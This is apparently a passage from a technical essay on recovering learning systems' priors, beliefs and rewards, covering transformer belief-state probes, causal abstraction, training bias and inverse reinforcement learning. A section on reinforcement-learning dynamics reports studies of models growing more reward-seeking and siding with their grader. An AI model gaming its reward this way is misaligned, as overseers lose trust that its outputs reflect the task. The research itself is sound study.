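The edit to the two-weights program has three times as much effect after a head as after a tail, because the heads-leaning coin then has three times the weight. No edit to a single entry in the lookup table behaves this way. A network that holds two separate coin hypotheses should therefore contain something that acts like a coin's bias and whose influence rises and falls with that coin's weight, while a network that treats the game as one compound process doesn't need this.

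### Belief states in small transformers

Most research of this kind has looked for posterior weights. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on data from *hidden Markov models*, which move at random between hidden states and emit a symbol at each move. An observer who knows the model but sees only the symbols can use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each hidden state, and these probabilities are the observer's *belief state*. In the coin game, the hidden state is the coin in play, and it never changes.

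One of the models, Mess3, has three hidden states and three symbols. Each belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about the hidden state, and the belief states for all possible histories form a fractal. The researchers recorded the 64 numbers in the transformer's final layer after each history and fitted a *linear probe*, a linear regression that predicts the belief state from those numbers. The probe recovered the fractal, which became clearer as training went on. It also worked when fitted to 20% of the data and tested on the rest. When the researchers shuffled which belief state went with which history, the probe mapped every history to the center of the triangle.

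Another process, RRXOR, repeatedly produces two random bits and then a bit that shows whether they differ. An observer who doesn't know where the cycle starts can have 36 belief states. Many of them imply the same forecast for the next bit, so a transformer that stored only that forecast would represent those states identically. The distances between the transformer's representations instead matched the distances between belief states closely (R² = 0.95) and the distances between next-bit forecasts poorly (R² = 0.31). The researchers had to combine the activations from all layers to find this structure.

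Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, found similar results in both recurrent networks and transformers. A device with a single quantum bit of memory can generate one of their processes, but no hidden Markov model with finitely many states can. The networks' activations matched the belief states of the quantum model. Across three processes, the similarities between pairs of histories matched the theory with an R² of at least 0.99, compared with 0.36 to 0.88 for approximations that use only the last three symbols. Untrained networks fitted poorly. The quantum example shows that a network can keep what it needs for prediction in a form other than probabilities over a finite list of hidden states.

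### Why a decodable posterior is weak evidence

A belief state is a function of the history, and any good predictor needs the information in it. Finding it in the activations is therefore little evidence about how the network makes its predictions. Riechers and colleagues note that many models can generate the same process, and that the geometry of the minimal belief states depends only on the process. That geometry can't show which of those models, if any, the network uses.

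In the coin game, let q be the posterior weight of the heads-leaning coin. The probability of heads on the next toss is

1/4 + q/2.

Because this is a linear function of q, a linear probe that recovers one recovers the other equally well. A network that computes only the forecast will appear to contain the posterior. The blended hypotheses from earlier, in which the coin is heads-leaning with probability a or tails-leaning with probability a, cause the same trouble. The posterior weight of the heads-leaning blend is

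(1 − a) + (2a − 1) × q.

If a is 0.8, this weight is 0.65 after one head, while q is 0.75. For any a above one half, a linear probe recovers both weights with exactly the same R².

A probe can succeed even on an untrained network. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) studied transformers that predict two interacting processes. In one setup, linear probes on an untrained network explained at least 83% of the variance in the belief states. The sequences were only eight symbols long, so random activations probably preserved enough of the history for a regression to recover the belief states. A high R² therefore means little unless the tester compares it with the R² for an untrained network.

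### How a transformer computes its beliefs

Evidence about intermediate steps can rule out some ways of reaching the same forecast. Bayes' rule updates a belief one symbol at a time, but a transformer's attention mechanism gathers information from all earlier positions at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what attention would compute if each earlier symbol contributed separately:

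starting belief + the sum over earlier symbols of (belief given that symbol alone − starting belief).

In the coin game, each head would add 1/4 to the weight of the heads-leaning coin. Three heads would bring the weight to 1.25, which is too large to be a probability. The true posterior is 0.96, so a later step would have to correct the result.

One-layer transformers trained on Mess3 work much like this. After attention, their activations form a fractal that differs from that of the belief states, and the next stage of the network turns it into the belief-state fractal. The theory also predicts how much attention each symbol receives. For one version of Mess3, each further step into the past should reduce a symbol's influence to 55% of its previous value, and the trained network's attention followed this pattern closely.

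These networks reach nearly the right posterior without updating it step by step. In a one-layer transformer, later positions have no access to the final belief at an earlier position. If a tester edits that belief after the third toss, expecting the change to carry over to the fourth, the edit will have no effect there, even if the network's forecasts are perfectly Bayesian. A failed edit can therefore mean that the tester was wrong about the procedure rather than the prior.

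### One joint process or several separate ones

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, compared two descriptions that make identical predictions. They ran five independent processes side by side and combined their outputs into a single symbol, so nothing in the data marked the separate parts. An observer can track all combinations of hidden states jointly, which takes 242 numbers, or each process separately, which takes 10.

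Eleven dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the trained transformers' activations. This is close to the 10 expected if the networks represent each process separately, and far from the 135 expected if they represent the processes jointly. Each process also had its own set of directions, nearly perpendicular to the others. Even networks with more than enough capacity for the joint representation learned the compact, separate one.

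The researchers then replaced some symbols with random ones, which made beliefs about the five processes depend on one another, so tracking the processes separately lost information. The networks still began by using about ten dimensions, and used more later when there was a lot of noise. Separate representations early in training may therefore reflect a bias of the training procedure, even when the data don't justify them.

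Ehrlich and colleagues did the reverse by hiding one of two interacting processes from the network, so that tracking the processes separately was not enough. The theory predicted that the number of dimensions needed would rise from 8 to about 22. In the trained networks, it rose from 16 to 27 on average. The change was in the predicted direction in every comparison, but dimension counts are evidently only a rough guide. They wouldn't help in the coin game, because the two-coin posterior and the compound process's forecast each take one number.

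### Editing a network's beliefs

Ehrlich and colleagues also tested whether networks use the beliefs that probes find. In the network's activations, they replaced the belief about one process with one from an unrelated sequence and left the belief about the other process unchanged. The edit closed about 98% of the gap between the network's original forecast and that of a Bayesian who held the new pair of beliefs. Partial edits moved the forecast part of the way, which suggests that the network had learned how forecasts depend on beliefs rather than just memorizing particular cases.

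The edits didn't work for every process. Probes sometimes picked out directions that correspond to a belief but have little effect on the output. To get good results, the researchers had to fit the regression in the other direction, predicting activations from beliefs.

An edit of this kind shows that the network uses a quantity, which a probe can't show, but it doesn't necessarily show what the quantity is. In the coin game, raising q raises the forecast whether q represents the weight of a coin, the weight of a blend or the forecast itself. To distinguish these descriptions, the tester needs an edit like the ones in the table, which changes something only one description includes. Ehrlich and colleagues also prove that any joint process of two sequences can come from two agents that respond to each other, so a successful split into agents doesn't mean the data came from two agents. A process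 may have several such splits, and nobody yet knows which one a transformer will favor.

### Many explanations of one small network

Even if an internal explanation passes every test, others may pass too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, that they could check possible explanations exhaustively.

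They began by looking for *circuits*, parts of the network that can do the whole task with everything else removed, and found 85 perfect ones. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistent with its activations. Each circuit had 535.8 valid interpretations on average, or 45,543 in total.

Starting from the algorithm didn't solve the problem. The researchers took two ways to compute XOR from simpler gates and searched for groups of neurons that could implement each gate. They tested each match by replacing those neurons' activations with those from a different input and checking whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

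As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that started with algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation.

Part of the reason is that XOR has only four possible inputs, which place few constraints on an explanation. Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, although the decline stopped at about four gates. More realistic data don't guarantee a unique explanation. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

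### Mapping any algorithm onto any network

The tests above use some form of *causal abstraction*. A tester proposes a map between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables, then checks whether editing the activations has the same effect as editing the corresponding variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it. The proof requires a countable set of possible inputs and enough neurons to match the algorithm's steps. Each layer must also keep different inputs distinct and be able to lead to every output.

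If a layer keeps different inputs distinct, a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input from the activations and calculate any variable the algorithm uses. When the tester edits that variable, the map can supply activations that make the rest of the network give the required answer. The map itself does the algorithm's computation, so a tester could "find" two coins in a network that only looks up forecasts in a table. Nayebi's convergence result leaves a similar gap, since it shows that two agents' memories match only up to a recoding.

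In practice, a flexible map can fit an algorithm even to a network that can't do the task. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on sentences in which one person gives something to another and the model has to name the recipient. The proposed algorithm had one internal variable, the order of the names. With a flexible map, it fitted randomly initialized models perfectly. For the largest model, a map with eight layers gave a nearly perfect fit at every stage of training, including long before the model could do the task.

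Findings that look informative with linear maps can also disappear with more flexible ones. In a small network that compared pairs of inputs, certain variables seemed to become hard to find in the third layer when the researchers used linear maps, but were easy to find with a nonlinear map. For one proposed algorithm, however, even the nonlinear maps did no better than about 50%, which the researchers attribute to the maps' limited size.

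### Narrowing the choice

One reply is to allow only simple maps, such as linear ones. This restriction would have prevented the worst errors with Pythia, because linear maps came close to a perfect fit only in the fully trained model. But it can also rule out a correct explanation. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that predicts RRXOR perfectly, although it doesn't represent belief states linearly. Simple maps don't guarantee a unique answer either. Méloux and colleagues tied each variable to a particular group of neurons and still found 159 matches, and a linear probe can't distinguish between the two coins and their blends.

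Another reply is to demand correct predictions about new interventions, preferably of a kind that played no part in finding the explanation. Sutter and colleagues measured accuracy on examples they hadn't used to fit their map, but these had the same kind of sentence and the same kind of edit, and they had trained the map specifically to make such edits succeed. Random networks passed this test. Ehrlich and colleagues fitted their map only to predict activations from beliefs, so the interventions' effect on the forecasts was a real test.

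Even evidence from inside the network can separate two explanations only if they predict different results. Suppose two ways of matching an explanation's variables to neurons place the same variable in different groups. Both may be right, because a network can store the same information twice. A tester could set the two groups to conflicting values and see which one the output follows.

Simplicity is a third way to choose between explanations, and it is most useful when the tester counts the complexity of both the map and the algorithm. Maps with only one or two layers didn't fit the largest Pythia model perfectly early in training but eventually did, so the complexity of the map reflects something the model learned. But nobody has a principled rule for how much accuracy to give up for a simpler map. Sparsity didn't single out one explanation in the XOR networks, and Méloux and colleagues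 doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation.

The shortest explanation can also be false. A lookup table for the first eight coin tosses needs 255 entries, while the two-coin program needs a few lines. If a network uses the table, preferring short programs will lead to the wrong explanation, and editing a single entry will reveal the mistake. It is therefore safer to use simplicity to break ties between explanations that have passed the same interventions.

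### From small networks to large ones

The evidence for belief states comes from small networks trained on processes that researchers designed, so they could calculate the correct belief state for every history. The 2024 experiments used processes with three to five hidden states, and the transformers that Ehrlich and colleagues edited had four layers and read eight symbols at a time. Nobody can calculate the correct belief states for ordinary text. Shai and colleagues expect them to have more dimensions than a language model has room for, so the model would have to compress them in some unknown way. Ehrlich and colleagues think the crucial next step toward studying language models is to find beliefs without knowing them in advance. The Pythia experiments used real language models, but on one narrow task, and they are mainly evidence about the method's flaws.

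A tester could put coin tosses from a known process in a large model's prompt, calculate the posterior under several candidate priors, and then search the network for a representation of any of these posteriors and edit it. Success would show how the model handles coin tosses, but not which hypotheses it would use in a different setting.

Nearly all these networks were also pure predictors, so the experiments offer no evidence about how to find a utility or a worst-case rule. A tester could in principle use the same procedure to look for either. If a learner's credal set gives red a chance between 0.3 and 0.7, its activations might represent both ends of that range. Raising the lower end should make bets on red more attractive and leave bets on black unchanged. A tester could practice on a network trained to imitate Aryal and colleagues' infra-Bayesian program.

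## Evidence from the training run

Two networks that give identical answers at the end of training can still differ in what they would learn next. Someone with the training data, the starting weights and the *checkpoints* (versions of the network saved during training) can look for the cause of the difference. They can also see what the learner did while it was still uncertain, when its assumptions most affected its behavior.

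### Training bias as a prior over functions

Before training begins, a network's weights are random numbers, and each random setting makes the network compute some function. The probability of getting a function f this way is a prior over functions, P(f). Suppose we kept drawing new weights until the network happened to fit all the training data. If the data contain no errors, every function either fits them or doesn't, so Bayes' rule gives

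P(f | data) = P(f) / (the sum of P over all functions that fit the data).

If two functions both fit, and one was 1,000 times as probable as the other before training, it is still 1,000 times as probable afterward.

Random guessing would take far too long to train a large network, so people use *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), which makes many small changes to the weights, each of which reduces the error on a small batch of data. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared the two methods. They typically trained between 10,000 and a million copies of a network, each from new random weights, and stopped each one when it classified every training example correctly. They counted two copies as the same function if both gave the same labels to a set of test examples. They estimated the Bayesian probabilities with a formula that is exact for infinitely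 wide networks.

The two sets of probabilities matched closely for several kinds of network, on tasks that included handwritten digits and film reviews. The Bayesian probabilities of functions that fit the training data ranged over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and SGD mostly found the few simple functions with the highest probabilities. Mingard and colleagues concluded that most of the bias comes from how weights translate into functions, and that SGD itself adds little. Different variants of SGD still produced slightly different distributions.

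This comparison is coarse. A test set of 100 examples with binary labels allows 2¹⁰⁰ functions, and training a million networks can show only the most common. Two functions that agree on the test set may also disagree elsewhere, where an observer would most like to know the network's assumptions. The networks had wide layers, which makes the formula more accurate. Mingard and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Wenzel and colleagues that used sampling to approximate finite-width Bayesian networks and found larger differences from SGD. All the tasks were binary classifications, and every network started from random weights, whereas developers usually train a deployed language model in several stages.

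### Estimating the bias from one network

Training a million copies of a large network is impractical. Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, show how to estimate some kinds of training bias from a single run. Training often stops before the error reaches its minimum, so the error still has a slope at the final weights. They treat these as the weights that would minimize the sum of the error and a penalty, called a *regularizer*. At the minimum of that sum, the two slopes cancel, so the penalty's slope is equal and opposite to the error's.

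For example, suppose a network has one weight, θ, its error is ½(θ − 2)², and training stops at θ = 1.5. The slope of the error there is −0.5. A penalty of ½mθ² has a slope of 1.5m, so m must be 1/3 for the slopes to cancel. However, a penalty of 0.5 × |θ| fits just as well. A second weight can distinguish the two penalties, because the slope of the quadratic penalty grows with the weight, while the other's is the same for every positive weight. In general, the method can't distinguish penalties whose slopes point in the same direction. It also considers only the family of penalties that the researcher proposes.

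Rudoler and colleagues first showed that the method recovered penalties they had added themselves, as well as the quadratic penalty that theory predicts when training stops early. In deep networks too complicated for an exact formula, they then used it to measure the quadratic effect of *dropout*, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

When the right answer is unknown, one suggested test is to remove the training feature under study, add the estimated penalty in its place and train again. If the new network matches the old one, the penalty has the same effect on the training data, though this doesn't mean that the original procedure used it. Adding a quadratic penalty is equivalent to choosing the most probable weights under a Gaussian prior. The method can therefore yield something like a prior, but over weights rather than functions, and many settings of the weights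 may compute the same function.

### What pretraining leaves behind

In *pretraining*, a network learns from a large, general dataset. *Fine-tuning* then adapts it to a narrower task. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) works out exactly how pretraining affects fine-tuning in *diagonal linear networks*. These networks output a weighted sum of their input features, and each feature's coefficient is computed from products of first-layer and second-layer weights.

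Many sets of coefficients may fit the fine-tuning data perfectly. The theorem states that training chooses the set with the lowest total penalty, where a coefficient of z on a feature adds

q(z) = (s/4) × (1 − √(1 + u²) + u × arcsinh(u)), with u = 2z/s.

The number s differs between features and depends on pretraining:

s = 2c(1 + ρ)(1 + √(1 + (b/c)²)) + γ².

Here b is the feature's coefficient after pretraining, and c is the overall size of the initial weights. The parameter ρ runs from −1, when only the second layer has any initial weight, to 1, when only the first does. The researchers reset the second-layer weights to γ before fine-tuning. The table's values come from the formulas with γ = 0, and a feature counts as used if b = 1.

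| Initial weights | Penalty for a coefficient of 1 on an unused feature | Penalty for a coefficient of 1 on a used feature | Doubling the coefficient on a used feature multiplies its penalty by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, layers equal (c = 10, ρ = 0) | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | 4.0 |
| Small, layers equal (c = 0.01, ρ = 0) | 1.81 | 0.23 | 3.5 |
| Small, first layer much smaller (c = 0.01, ρ = −0.99) | 4.11 | 2.15 | 2.3 |

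Only comparisons within a row matter. With large initial weights, pretraining makes almost no difference to what the network learns next. With small, equal initial weights, the network is strongly biased toward features it has already used. The last column shows whether the network spreads its reliance over many features or concentrates it on a few. When doubling a coefficient quadruples the penalty, many small coefficients incur a smaller total penalty than a few large ones. The difference shrinks as that factor falls from four toward two. A network with much smaller initial weights in its first layer is therefore still biased toward features it has already used, but is more likely to rely on only a few of them.

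Anguita and colleagues show that the balance between the layers, ρ, has no effect on the function that pretraining finds. Two networks with different ρ can therefore make identical predictions after pretraining but learn different functions from the same fine-tuning data. To detect the difference before fine-tuning, an observer would have to know the starting weights, examine the current ones or fine-tune copies, as the inductive bias probe does. In larger networks trained on images and modular arithmetic, the same choices about initial weights also affected how well fine-tuning generalized, although the exact formulas apply only to the simple networks.

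### Simple policies first

The bias of a training procedure can change as training goes on. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, study this with *singular learning theory*, which Sumio Watanabe developed to describe Bayesian learning in models where many parameter settings do the same thing. They consider an idealized learner that has seen n episodes and gives each setting w of a policy network's weights a probability proportional to

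prior(w) × exp(−n × estimated regret of w).

This learner's preferences depend on regret and on a measure of complexity, the *local learning coefficient* λ, which reflects how precisely the weights have to be set. Suppose a policy depends on two weights, x and y, and regret rises above its local minimum by x² + y². The area of settings with regret within ε of the minimum is then proportional to ε, so λ is 1. If regret rises by x² alone, y doesn't matter. Within any bounded region, the area is then proportional to √ε, so λ is ½. Making the tolerance ε 100 times smaller eliminates 99% of the settings in the first case and 90% in the second. A policy with a low λ is simple in the sense that many nearby settings produce nearly the same results.

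Elliott and colleagues prove that the negative logarithm of the learner's weight on a small region is approximately

n × regret + λ × log n

plus a constant shared by all regions. The regret term grows faster, so the learner will eventually prefer the better policy. But when n is small, a simple policy with higher regret can win. If the complex policy's coefficient is higher by 100 and its regret is lower by 0.1, the preference switches when n/log n = 100/0.1, which is after about 9,100 episodes. The switch is abrupt because the weights depend exponentially on these quantities.

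The proof assumes that no episode can turn out better than the optimal policy's average from the same starting point. This assumption holds in a deterministic environment but fails where an episode can beat that average by luck. The proof also needs another condition for policies that are only locally optimal. The theorem concerns the idealized learner, and its exact relationship to SGD is still open, so Elliott and colleagues used the theorem to generate predictions and tested them experimentally.

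They trained a network to guide a mouse to a piece of cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. In the main experiment, the cheese was always in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. There were only 14,520 possible positions, which allowed them to calculate the regret exactly. The mouse typically passed through three stages:

| Stage | Behavior | Average estimate of the local learning coefficient |
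|---|---|---|
| 1 | moves up or left at random, wherever the cheese is | 28 |
| 2 | heads for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 |
| 3 | goes straight to the cheese | 329 |

The averages come from 25 networks. Regret fell and the coefficient rose in sharp steps, one at each transition. When the mouse discounted future rewards less heavily, it took longer to reach the second stage, and with some settings it skipped that stage entirely. In the final stage, the coefficient gradually fell although the policy barely changed, which suggests that the network was finding a simpler way to do the same thing.

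These results give a reason to doubt the common assumption that a trained network has become optimal for its training tasks, so that an observer who knows those tasks can use them as the network's prior. Elliott and colleagues point out that a simpler, worse policy can persist if training stops too soon. If someone had stopped training during the second stage, an observer who made this assumption would have expected the mouse to always go to the cheese.

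We can't tell from the staircases what the second-stage mouse believes or wants. It may want to reach the corner, or it may want cheese and expect to find it in the corner, whatever it sees elsewhere on the grid. Both descriptions fit the same policy, so they have the same regret and coefficient. The coefficient counts nearby ways of setting the weights, and we can't infer from it which environments the mouse considers possible.

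### Inferring rewards from improvement

An agent that has finished learning mostly shows which action it considers best. An agent that is still improving also shows how large it thinks the differences are. Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, use this to infer rewards. They model an agent that updates its policy so that the new probability of each action is proportional to

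exp(value of the action under the old policy / τ),

where τ controls how random the agent is. If τ is 1 and the updated agent goes left 73% of the time and right 27%, then going left must be worth log(0.73/0.27), or about one point more. A fully trained agent that always went left would reveal only that left was better. The observer doesn't need to assume that the agent ever becomes optimal. But one number per state remains free, so potential shaping is just as hard to detect as it was for the Boltzmann-rational agent.

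*Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo et al., 2021) studies an observer who sees which arms a bandit player pulls but not the rewards. Many players choose the arm whose average reward so far plus a bonus for uncertainty is highest. One such bonus is √(2 log T/N), where T is the length of the game and N is the number of times the player has pulled that arm. Over a long game, these sums stay nearly equal across arms. Suppose a player pulls one of two arms 9,600 times and the other 400 times. The bonuses are 0.04 and 0.21, so the first arm's average reward must be about 0.17 higher.

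This estimate is less accurate when the player learns quickly, because a fast learner explores less. Even the player, who sees the rewards, can estimate an arm's average only to within an error that shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of times the arm has been pulled. Guo and colleagues prove a lower bound on the observer's error that captures this trade-off for any player, and give estimators that achieve the best possible trade-off for players that use such bonuses. These players pull a bad arm only about log T times in T rounds, so the error shrinks as 1/√(log T). Extending the game from 10,000 rounds to 100 million would reduce the error by less than a third.

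Both methods infer rewards and assume that the observer knows how the agent learns. If the observer knows the rewards instead, early choices can reveal the agent's prior. Suppose an agent chooses between a familiar arm that gives one point 45% of the time and an unfamiliar arm, and cares only about the next pull. If it has the all-coins prior, a single failure on the unfamiliar arm lowers its estimate from 0.50 to 0.33, and it switches to the familiar arm. If it has the two-coins prior, with success rates of 0.4 and 0.6, its estimates after one, two and three failures are 0.48, 0.46 and 0.446, so it switches after the third. Once the unfamiliar arm has succeeded many times, an agent with either prior will keep pulling it, so its choices will no longer reveal which prior it started with.

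An agent that plans ahead would tolerate more failures, because another pull might provide useful information. The observer therefore has to know how patient the agent is, or vary the length of the game to find out. In a training run, such early choices are evidence about the training algorithm's prior rather than the finished network's.

### Which traits training spreads

Reinforcement learning can be described as a kind of natural selection among behaviors. Let s be a score for some trait of a model's answers, such as 1 if the answer mentions the grader and 0 if it doesn't. Let w be an answer's new probability divided by its old one. Since w averages one,

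(new average of s) − (old average of s) = the covariance of w and s.

This is a version of the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Suppose 20% of answers mention the grader, and these earn a reward 70% of the time, compared with 50% for other answers. If a round of training scales each answer's probability in proportion to its expected reward, the share that mention the grader rises to 0.14/0.54, or 26%. This can happen even if mentioning the grader doesn't cause success, as long as it is more common in answers that succeed for some other reason.

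*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports an experiment on a simple policy that stores a separate probability for each action. The experiment kept the rewards fixed and varied how closely an artificial trait was correlated with good actions. The trait became more common when it accompanied good actions and less common when it accompanied bad ones. In a policy like this, a trait that no action displays has zero covariance with reward and can't spread. A large network is less predictable because reinforcing one answer also affects others.

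A trait's final frequency depends on both its starting frequency and how strongly training favored it, much as a posterior depends on both a prior and evidence. In the simplest model, each batch of training adds a fixed amount to a behavior's log-odds. A model that mentions its grader in 90% of answers might have started at 50% and gained 2.2 in log-odds, or started at 1% and gained 6.8. The finished policy is the same in both cases, but only the second suggests strong pressure from the rewards. Measuring the frequency in a checkpoint from before reinforcement learning would distinguish them.

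*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses this idea to make forecasts. The researchers measured how often each behavior occurred before reinforcement learning and how many standard deviations its rewards were above those of the alternatives. They fitted one learning constant to a single training run and used it to predict the reward gains in others. They could also predict whether training would amplify or suppress a misbehavior under different reward functions, using the same constant. Predictions based on starting frequencies alone were less accurate.

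Some training rules depend on the starting point even more than Bayes' rule does. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes a rich-get-richer effect, in which behaviors that are already common have an advantage. In the basic policy gradient method with two possible behaviors, for example, the log-odds change at a rate proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the favored one. That rate is about 25 times as high at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.01, because a behavior that the model rarely tries is rarely rewarded.

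*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) proposes Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers verified it across different training pipelines and models.

One such pressure may be the variety of the training tasks. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In its toy model, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out very rare.

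Training in varied environments can favor general strategies over local habits. As a simplified example, suppose a strategy becomes 1% more common relative to its rivals each time training reinforces it. Over 1,000 rounds in one environment, a general strategy that works everywhere and a habit that works only there both grow by a factor of about 21,000. If the rounds are divided equally among ten environments, the general strategy still grows by that factor, but each local habit is reinforced in only 100 rounds and grows by a factor of 2.7. A general strategy that began a thousand times rarer than the local habits would then end up about eight times as common.

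This would fit the finding by Højmark and colleagues that later versions of o3 sided more with their grader. But *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) found no such effect when the same test was run on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo's training may have been shorter or less varied, or the effect may depend on something else about o3. For now, it is safer to treat increased reward-seeking as a finding about one training run than as a general consequence of reinforcement learning.

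### From the procedure's prior to the network's

These methods find priors only over weights, functions or behaviors, and there is no general rule for converting those priors into a finished network's in-context prior.

Suppose a training procedure produces a two-coins forecaster in 90% of runs and an all-coins forecaster in the rest. After nine heads in ten tosses, the two-coins forecaster gives 0.59 and the all-coins forecaster gives 0.83. The average forecast across runs is 0.62, but no individual network makes this forecast. The 90% is the probability that the procedure produces a two-coins forecaster, not the weight that any forecaster gives to a coin.

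The procedure's bias does affect a network's prior where the training data don't determine it. For example, if networks were trained on sequences of up to 100 tosses from the 0.4 and 0.6 coins, fewer than one in a billion of those sequences would contain 90 heads. After 90 heads in 100 tosses, a network that applied the two-coins rule everywhere would forecast 0.60, while one that switched from that rule to Laplace's for extreme sequences would forecast 0.89. Both would fit the training data almost perfectly, so the procedure's bias would determine which one training produced.

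A tester could train several hundred small networks from different starting weights, show each one 90 heads in 100 tosses, and count how many make each forecast. This would give a well-founded expectation about the next network trained the same way. With a large model, the tester would have to rely on smaller versions, whose biases might differ. If the model itself is available, testing it on the same tosses gives a more direct answer than any number of other training runs.

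## Deciding whether the recovered structure is good enough

Several descriptions will usually fit whatever evidence an investigator collects, so the investigator needs a rule for when to stop. The investigator can stop when every description left in the identified set gives the same answer to the question the description is meant to answer, or when the answers are so close that the difference wouldn't change anyone's decision.

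Someone who knows the majority guesser's policy and only wants to predict its next guess can stop at once, even though the all-coins and two-coins learners both remain possible. They would need to narrow the candidates further to know whether it will still guess when the penalty for a mistake is two points.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) takes this approach to agents whose models of the world an observer can identify only in part. It seeks the set of actions such an agent might take, without necessarily listing the models that fit its behavior. *Counterfactual Analysis in Empirical Games* (2024) does something similar in economics, starting from the parameter values that an earlier analysis could not rule out and working out what they imply about a new situation. The same identified set can therefore be used for many questions, and it may determine the answers to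 some but barely narrow the answers to others.

### When ambiguity about rewards is harmless

Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate make the rule precise for rewards in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Let f(R) be the behavior that a reward R produces, and let g(R) be whatever someone wants to compute from the reward, such as the best policy in some environment. The ambiguity is harmless for that use if, for every pair of rewards,

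f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

For a Boltzmann-rational agent in a known environment, all the rewards that explain its policy rank all policies in the same order, so an observer can use any of those rewards in that environment. An agent that always chooses optimally reveals less. If it always takes tea when it could have coffee or water, the observer knows it likes tea best but not which of the other two it would take if the tea ran out.

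These guarantees no longer hold when the environment changes. Suppose a robot can press a button that opens a red door or a blue door with equal probability. The robot might get 1 point whichever door opens, or it might get 101 points for red and lose 99 for blue. Both rewards average 1 point, so the robot behaves the same under either. If a repair raises the chance of red to 0.51, pressing the button is still worth 1 point under the first reward but is worth 3 under the second. Under a third reward, which takes away 99 points for red and gives 101 for blue, pressing is now worth −1, and the robot should stop. With larger canceling amounts, even a tiny change in the probabilities could have the same effect.

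Skalse and Abate measure the difference between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. This difference tracks how much someone could lose by optimizing one reward instead of the other. They prove that if the transition probabilities change at all, rewards that were equivalent before can differ by the maximum of 1.

The same is true of the discount factor. The earlier kitchen rewards cancel only if the robot's discount factor is 0.9. At 0.95, a robot that enters the kitchen and stays there gains 9 points and then loses a total of 19, so it has a good reason to keep out.

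### Small errors in the assumed model

A false assumption about the agent can lead an observer to wrong conclusions even if the observer never changes the environment. Skalse and Abate work out which errors each behavioral model tolerates. The table assumes unlimited data and an agent that takes every action with nonzero probability, except where the observer assumes perfect optimality.

| Observer's assumption | Error | Is the inferred ranking of policies still right? | Are the inferred optimal policies still right? |
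|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | wrong amount of randomness | yes | yes |
| Boltzmann-rational | wrong formula, but the agent does take the best actions most often | not guaranteed | yes |
| Perfectly optimal | any | not guaranteed | not guaranteed |
| Either | slightly wrong discount factor | not guaranteed | not guaranteed |
| Either | slightly wrong transition probabilities | not guaranteed | not guaranteed |

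The amount of randomness is harmless because it only changes the scale of the reward. Doubling all of an agent's rewards changes its behavior exactly as halving the randomness of its choices would. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds the same rescaling for a closely related model of behavior when the observer watches an expert in several environments.

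The doors example shows why slightly wrong transition probabilities are more serious. An observer who believes that red and blue are equally likely may settle on the reward of 101 and −99, thinking the two amounts cancel. If the chance of red is actually 0.51, they don't cancel. Skalse and Abate prove that, however small the mistake in the probabilities, no model of this kind can guarantee an error below 0.5 on their scale, about the distance between two unrelated rewards.

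Rust showed in 1994 that choices don't reveal an agent's discount factor without further restrictions, as *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) explains. This is a particular problem because observers often have to guess the discount factor.

Small errors in measuring the policy can also reverse an inferred preference. If one action is worth 0.01 points more than another, a Boltzmann-rational agent might choose it 50.25% of the time. An observer who estimates 49.75% will infer that the agent prefers the other action.

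These worst-case results depend on rather special rewards. The measurement problem arises for agents that are almost indifferent, and Skalse and Abate suggest excluding rewards that are very close to zero. The door problem requires large rewards that nearly cancel. If the observer has reason to think that every door is worth between -5 and 5 points, an error of 0.01 in the probability changes the value of the button by at most 0.1 points. This bound depends heavily on the assumed size of the rewards, so the observer should state that assumption.

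### Five descriptions of one bettor

The coin game shows how the stopping rule works in practice. A bettor plays the version with the 3/4 and 1/4 coins, and so far a tester has seen only that for the first ten tosses it always guesses the face that is ahead. At least five descriptions fit:

- The even-handed bettor considers the two coins equally likely and wants to win points.
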